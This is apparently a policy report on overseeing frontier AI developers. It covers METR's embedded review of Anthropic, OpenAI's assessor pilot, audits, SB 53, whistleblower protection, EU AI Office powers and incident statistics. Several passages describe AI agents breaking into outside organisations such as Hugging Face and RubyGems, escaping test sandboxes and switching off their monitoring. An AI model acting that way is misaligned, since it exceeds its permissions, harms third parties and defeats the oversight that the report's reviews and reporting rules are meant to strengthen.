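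Access to unreleased models made a large difference. Their scores make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue this. Interviews and polls were less useful. Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this figure as very loose evidence.

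### What Anthropic removed, and how it responded

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's publications. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to state when its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

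Anthropic did not dispute the main findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, but in explaining why, it did not concede that its July models had crossed it.

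Anthropic has been less willing to share the evidence. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't prevent a committee from reading it in private.

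Byrne's argument is good, although each extra reader adds some risk of a leak. Anthropic could also let a second evaluator examine the same evidence under METR's terms and publish whether it agrees. This would reveal nothing new to competitors, and the public would no longer depend on one group's judgement.

METR's review came out 83 days after the risk report and almost four months after the period the report covered. A check this slow can correct the record, but overseers can't use it to judge whether a model that staff started using last week is safe.

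### Reviewing a document and working inside the company

METR has reviewed other Anthropic documents with much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but requested no redactions. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

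A review of this kind can still improve a report. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and METR later published an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the report. But reviewers who see only what the developer sends them are unlikely to notice a fact the developer has left out.

Testing a finished model can also miss risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Other risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an evaluator can check those procedures only from inside the company.

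### How Anthropic's terms compare with OpenAI's

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, describes its arrangement with six METR staff. OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

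| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the project |
| Who sets the scope | METR controlled its methods and conclusions in the research assessment, but Anthropic could refuse requests | OpenAI agrees a scope with each assessor |
| Who may redact or delay | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
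| Who may publish | METR, without an Anthropic veto | Each assessor, with limits that vary |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four assessors have different tasks and terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
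| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on extra access |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most restrictive publishing rule. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may publish results only on released models. An unreleased model powered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so under this rule the public might learn nothing about a similar model. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.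 The committee can press the company to act, but it is not a regulator.

Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend, and Apollo finds no log to confirm it. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken claims by employees, but it also gives the company control over some of the most useful evidence.

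Mowshowitz concludes that the pilot is welcome but falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found it much more restrictive than the pledge, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot's terms have one strength, though. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so OpenAI has something to lose by refusing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes similar rights for Apollo to explain the limits of its pilot.

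Some critics reject the whole approach. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

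METR has since published a finding that Anthropic had good reason to dislike, which weakens Gyges's charge in September that METR can't be independent. Gyges's point about authority still stands, because Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. Only a law could give assessors a right of access that a developer can't withdraw after a disagreement.

### Audits

An auditor compares what a company did with what its rules require. When Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, auditors will be able to check large developers against the written promises in the safety frameworks those developers must publish. Neither California nor New York requires an audit.

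Audits work best on specific promises. If a developer promises to check the internet connection before each test, an auditor can ask for the records. Suppose the developer ran 1,000 tests in a year and skipped the check in 20 of them. An auditor who examined 50 tests at random would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one failure. With 150 tests, the chance would be about 96%. When an audit reports no failures, an overseer should therefore ask how many records the auditor examined and who chose them.

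Auditors will find it much harder to fail a developer that promises only to "take appropriate precautions." An annual audit can also come too late, since a developer may introduce and replace several models between audits. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do in financial audits, the auditors have a reason not to be too strict.

### Bans on false statements

SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties.

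Because the ban covers misleading statements, a developer can't always defend itself by showing that each sentence was literally true. But proving a violation usually requires internal records. Without METR's access, nobody outside Anthropic could have compared the public sentence about research speed with the private estimate behind it. Even with both, a violation would be hard to show, since the company's central estimate was below 2.

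In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent claim that a developer had broken its framework under SB 53. The group compared OpenAI's framework with the company's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "High". According to the Midas Project, the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place before release.

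Fortune reported that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without supervision. OpenAI's tests, which measured this ability indirectly, suggested that the model lacked it.

The Midas Project raised a serious question using only public documents. It could not settle the question because the answer depends partly on how autonomous the model was. OpenAI held most of the evidence on autonomy, which the attorney general could demand. A developer can avoid this kind of dispute by correcting an unclear framework before a release rather than explaining afterwards what it meant.

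Careful readers can also find facts that a developer disclosed without drawing much attention to them. Most coverage of Anthropic's August report led with its higher rating for misalignment risk. The Next Web judged a later section more serious, because it revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

### Cruise's incomplete crash report

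In an older example from road safety, an accurate account left out the worst part. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Its first reports described the collision but not the dragging. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed the cars, the video Cruise showed department officials on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. The department learned from another government agency that the car had then moved again, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

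| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice, November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, under an agreement to defer prosecution |

Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. The fines were small for a company of its size, and losing its permits did far more damage. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

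The omission surfaced because the car's cameras had recorded everything and two agencies compared what they knew. An overseer of AI developers can likewise ask for the full log of an incident as well as the company's summary, and check the summary against the accounts other regulators received. In an AI incident, the omitted part might be what an agent did after staff thought they had stopped it.

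### Whistleblowers

An employee may know that a report is false when nobody outside the company has any reason to doubt it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing wrongdoing or adopting rules that prevent them from doing so. This protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

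The protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not disclosures to journalists. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court may order the developer to pay the employee's legal fees.

Large developers must also give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They must give the employee monthly updates on the investigation and share disclosures at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those the employee accuses. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the whistleblower reports the state has received.

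The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protection is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher clearly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains test servers and notices an open internet connection might not, and contractors are not covered. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of employees who report violations of law, but it may not protect those who report an alarming event that breaks no law. Legislators should extend SB 53's protection to everyone who works on a developer's models or test systems, because the people who first see a failure often have no formal responsibility for safety.

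### Why a low count can mean safety or silence

An overseer can check a filed report more easily than it can detect a missing one. If a developer files two incident reports in a year, it may have good safeguards, or it may monitor its systems poorly or routinely withhold reports.

Evidence from medicine suggests that reporting systems can miss most incidents. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated what share of drug side effects went unreported. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

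If a developer files six reports but misses or withholds 94% of its incidents, it had 100 incidents. At 82% it had about 33, and at 98% it had 300. A second developer that had only six incidents and reported them all would look the same. These rates are a reason for caution, but they don't predict how much AI developers will underreport, because they come from busy doctors filing mostly voluntary reports, while companies have legal teams and a duty to report.

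An overseer can estimate how many incidents a developer has not reported by using a second, independent search. Suppose a developer has reported 30 control incidents, and embedded assessors searching its logs find 20, including five of the 30. The developer has reported a quarter of the incidents the assessors found. If it reported the same share of all its incidents, there were about 120 in total. This estimate is probably too low, because the developer and the assessors are both likely to find the most obvious incidents and miss the same subtle ones.

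An overseer can also compare the number of near misses and harmful events reported. Near misses are normally far more common, so a developer that reports two serious incidents and no near misses is probably not looking for near misses. To test detection, an assessor could stage a harmless imitation of a breach without warning the monitoring team and see whether anyone notices. If the team catches nine out of ten imitations but the company rarely files a report, the overseer has more reason to think that incidents are rare, though managers could still be withholding reports.

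## What regulators do with the reports

A regulator that receives an incident report must first decide how quickly to act on it. Suppose two reports arrive together. In one, an agent switched off its monitoring in a laboratory, and staff have already shut the agent down. In the other, an agent escaped through a flaw in test software that several companies use. Neither agent hurt anyone, but the second report is more urgent because another developer's agent could find the same flaw at any time.

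The regulator should ask the developer which version of the software failed, then warn everyone else who runs it. The warning doesn't need to name the company. CISA publishes a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are using, and readers can act on an entry without knowing who the victims were. Later, the regulator does the slower work of investigating whether the developer broke the law, comparing the report with others and considering whether to change the rules.

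The EU's AI Office can do much more of this work than California's Cal OES.

| Step | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Question the developer | The AI Office can demand documents and information | SB 53's reporting section gives Cal OES no such power, though the attorney general can issue a subpoena |
| Examine the model | The AI Office can demand access and run its own tests | No equivalent in the reporting section |
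| Require changes | The AI Office can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No equivalent in the reporting section |
| Impose a penalty | The Commission can fine the developer | The attorney general can sue |

### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documentation, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. The Commission has been able to fine developers since the same day, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request.

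Under its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, including every level of access the developer gives its own employees. The developer may not add restrictions that would seriously hinder the evaluation. If necessary, it must switch off logs of what the evaluators do, to keep the evaluation confidential. On paper, this is far more access than OpenAI's embedded assessors receive, and a developer can't end the arrangement after a disagreement.

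The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. To judge their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, which have agreements with the companies they would examine.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It could, for example, keep a model off the EU market if it made a preliminary finding that the developer had broken the law and saw a risk of serious harm to health or safety.

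### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Commission announced on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

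These requests were broad checks. According to Soares, they covered how companies secure their models, allow independent testing and monitor them after release. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about their agents' break-ins at outside organisations. The Office judged the documents insufficient and later sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. It wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

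The press accounts give no details of what was missing from the documents, so other developers cannot use the accounts to learn what the Office considers sufficient. The Office could publish a list of common omissions without naming either company.

### RubyGems

Some incidents that interest regulators are never reported to them. On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

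A Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Both Euractiv and Soares say the AI Act required a report, but the spokesperson's statement, as Euractiv gives it, establishes only that OpenAI did not file one. Whether the Act required one depends partly on what the agents did, and OpenAI and the researchers disagree about that.

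Euractiv also lists the takeover of a German-language website among the incidents OpenAI did not report. That conflicts with Hennis's account, in which the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about a German wiki. Euractiv linked to its own earlier story, so it may have missed a late filing.

The RubyGems case shows why the Office also needs information from people outside the developer. The Office has launched a complaint tool and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An outside researcher's evidence is most useful if the Office compares it with the developer's logs before the developer deletes them.

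### Whether the EU has opened a formal investigation

The Commission had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic as of 6 December 2026, but it was preparing to. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January.

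Euronews, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that the EU was investigating both companies (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*), and Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that the AI Office had opened an investigation. Officials who demand documents about a break-in are investigating it in the everyday sense, but a request for information doesn't show that a formal case exists, because the implementing act lets the Commission use its powers before it opens proceedings.

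Formal proceedings could lead to fines for the companies. The Commission would have to send them its preliminary findings and give them at least 21 days to reply in writing. The companies could also ask to see the evidence in the Commission's file. If the Commission found no grounds for a fine, it would close the case, but it could reopen it if a company had supplied incomplete or misleading information.

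Lawyers dispute whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable, but the case may not depend on that. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The companies can answer that the Act exempts research. The Commission has told Soares that developers' duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which suggests it will read the exemption narrowly.

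How the Commission treats OpenAI could also affect what other developers report. OpenAI notified the Office about Hugging Face but not about RubyGems. If the Commission imposes a fine over Hugging Face, it should give OpenAI clear credit for the notification, or other developers may conclude that it is safer not to report.

### How California handles reports

Under the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack, Cal OES must review incident reports from developers and may review those from members of the public. It must restrict summaries of internal-use risk to staff with a specific need to know. It can pass incident reports to other state bodies and the federal government, but the reporting section doesn't require it to reply to the developer, investigate the cause or warn other companies.

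From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The first edition may contain very little, because no AI breakout had clearly met the state's definition by the end of November. Keeping companies anonymous will also be hard because there are so few. If the report described a loss of control in a robotics laboratory that newspapers had already covered, readers would know which company it involved. Cal OES could still give the number of incidents in each legal category, the typical delay before detection and the kinds of safeguard that failed.

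Neither Cal OES nor the AI Office appears to have published a count of the incident reports it has received. A count would reveal almost nothing about any company, and even a count of zero would help legislators judge whether the reporting threshold is too high.

US enforcement has so far relied more on public disclosures than on reports under SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI in September after the Hugging Face attack, although Cal OES had decided that the attack fell below the reporting threshold. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta then issued a subpoena about the security and risks of the company's models. Duball also describes reports of a Federal Trade Commission probe into OpenAI and other developers. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal hacking law is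 a poor fit because it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation.

Disclosures can change rules quickly. Curi and colleagues link the White House's demand for prompt reporting to Anthropic's disclosures about government websites in October. But rules written in response to one striking case may fit the next one badly. Regulators have to study many reports together to find out which failures are common.

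### Incident databases and a common format

The best-known collections of AI incidents depend on public information. The AI Incident Database gathers cases that people submit, mostly from news coverage, and the OECD's monitor searches news stories automatically. Both are useful for finding examples, but they are unlikely to include incidents that journalists ignore. A rise in their totals may reflect more harm from AI or just more news coverage.

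Confidential reports could fill some of the gaps if regulators collected the same information. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, published by the OECD in 2025, proposes a format with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, covering matters such as the kind of harm and the AI system involved. With a shared format, an analyst could combine reports from California and Brussels without guessing whether two fields mean the same thing. Regulators would still need to agree on what counts as an incident, because a threshold based on injury and one based on an agent's conduct produce different totals.

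No regulator has to use this format. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that transparency will be unreliable without agreed standards for reports and for the analysis that follows. They also want reports from every company involved in deploying a model. A developer that publishes its model's weights often can't see how other people use the model on their own computers. University of Toronto researchers showed in June that publicly available models can power a computer worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. If somebody released such a worm, the model's developer might learn about it from news reports.

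### Tracking incidents like a disease

Overseers could also track AI incidents the way epidemiologists track disease. Epidemiologists define what counts as a case, count cases in a known population, and compare people who fell ill with similar people who didn't.

Suppose investigators pool records of 50 test runs in which agents escaped and 200 similar runs in which they did not. The agent had an impossible task in 40 of the escapes and 60 of the other runs. The odds of an impossible task are therefore 40 to 10 among the escapes and 60 to 140 among the other runs, or about nine times as high among the escapes. This wouldn't prove that impossible tasks cause escapes, since the teams that set them might also build weaker sandboxes. But it would give every developer a reason to check its tests for impossible tasks. The investigations of the Hugging Face breach pointed to the same cause, but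 one incident can't show whether the pattern holds at other companies.

Regulators need records of both escapes and ordinary runs to compare the two, so they should ask developers for a random sample of ordinary runs as well as incident reports.

### Why counts need a measure of use

A developer whose agents do more work will usually have more incidents, even if its agents are just as safe as other developers' agents. In this invented example, two developers report all their incidents for a year.

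| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 40 | 12 |
| Tasks that agents performed | 200 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average length of a task | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| Hours that agents worked | 16.7 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million hours | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Developer A has more than three times as many incidents as Developer B. It has a third as many per task, but four times as many per hour worked. The hourly rate is probably the better measure here, since an agent that works for longer has more chances to go wrong, but a regulator should publish both rates.

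The choice can matter even more with real data. Anthropic first found three break-ins among about 141,000 test transcripts, or roughly 21 per million. Its wider search found four in about 481 million transcripts, or roughly 0.008 per million. The first rate is more than 2,500 times the second, mainly because the first search concentrated on hacking tests with unintended internet access. The first rate is a better measure of the danger of such tests, while the second is closer to the rate across Anthropic's work as a whole.

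Neither California's four reporting questions nor the nine items in the EU Code cover how much the developer uses its agents. To calculate incident rates, a regulator could request annual totals of agent-hours, divided into testing, other internal work and use by customers. The rates would still reflect only the incidents that developers notice and report.

### Whether reporting reduces harm

The closest evidence on whether reporting laws reduce harm comes from US state laws that require companies to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) that these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. States adopted the laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft in states with a new law against changes in states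 without one. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and adjusted for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

The effect is modest and the data are imperfect. Many victims never complain to the commission. A notification law may also make people more alert to identity theft and more likely to report it, which would hide part of any real fall in identity theft. Companies that operate nationally may notify customers in every state once one state requires it, which would make comparisons with states without laws less reliable. An earlier version of the study, with data only up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect.

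The result also may not apply to AI. Someone who receives a breach notice can cancel a credit card or watch their bank account, but a confidential report to Cal OES protects the public only if officials or the developer act on it.

A similar study of AI incident laws would be difficult. The same few developers operate in all the states, so researchers would have no separate group of companies without a reporting duty. They would also have no independent measure of harm like the identity theft complaints. If they counted incident reports instead, a law that improved reporting would appear to make AI more dangerous.

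Serious incidents are also too rare for researchers to readily detect a law's effect if it is small. Suppose there are ten a year and a law reduces them by 6.1%, or about 0.6 a year. The annual total would typically vary by about three through chance. Researchers would need roughly four centuries of data before the law and four after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual standard of statistical significance.

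Regulators can learn more quickly by measuring the steps that should lead to less harm. After each warning, they could ask every developer whether it found the same weakness and when it fixed it. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face passed a simple version of this test because it led Anthropic to search its records and find its own break-ins. But that announcement was public, so it doesn't show that confidential reports to a regulator work as well.

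### Staff and expertise

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

METR's review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took about 28 person-weeks, the equivalent of two and a half people working for 11 weeks. The AI Office would need about 280 person-weeks to examine the same question at ten developers, which would occupy a 40-person unit for seven weeks. Nobody in the unit could read incident reports during that time, and the developers might release new models before the unit finished. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the Office needs more resources and technical expertise to act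 immediately.

The Office can call on a panel of 60 outside experts, whom the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. It can issue an alert by simple majority, which allows the Commission to request information, evaluate a model or seek changes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel's members include Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which has an agreement with OpenAI. Such experience is valuable, but the Office should keep members out of decisions about companies their employers work with.

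Martino Lena argues that the Office has to enforce the law using definitions that developers largely set themselves, such as what counts as a conclusive test. More staff would not solve this problem. Lena proposes a public classification that would require developers to disclose their definitions without dictating what they should be. This would help officials see when two companies mean different things by "safe", but they would still need the expertise to decide which meaning is adequate.

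Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that if the Office restricts a model, the developer can say it has already shut that model down and replaced it. He suggests that regulators make clear which safeguards they might require, such as cutting off internet access until the developer fixes the problem. Such an order should cover the testing system as well as the model, or the next model could escape through the same gap.

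### Sharing between governments

A report filed with one government may be most useful to another. In the hypothetical theft of model weights, the developer notified the EU's AI Office on Thursday 14 January 2027, and the attack on the hospital was discovered on Saturday. No US state law required a report until the patient died, so unless the developer volunteered the information, American officials would have depended on a warning from the EU.

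The AI Office could not simply forward the report, because Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Negotiating one after a theft would take too long. California's law lets officials send incident reports to the federal government but does not mention other states or foreign governments. Its reporting section does not require federal agencies to send anything back.

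Governments have good reasons to be cautious about sharing reports. Each extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal the report, and a country might use details of a model's hacking abilities to attack its rivals. Governments can avoid much of this risk by sharing only the warning. Hospitals in California would need to know what the attackers were doing and how to block it, but not which company had lost its model.

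The simplest way to share the full report with other regulators is to ask the developer's permission in advance. A reporting form could list other regulators and let the developer tick those that may receive a copy. Most large developers will have to report to several regulators anyway, and they would answer fewer repeated questions if the regulators worked from the same document.
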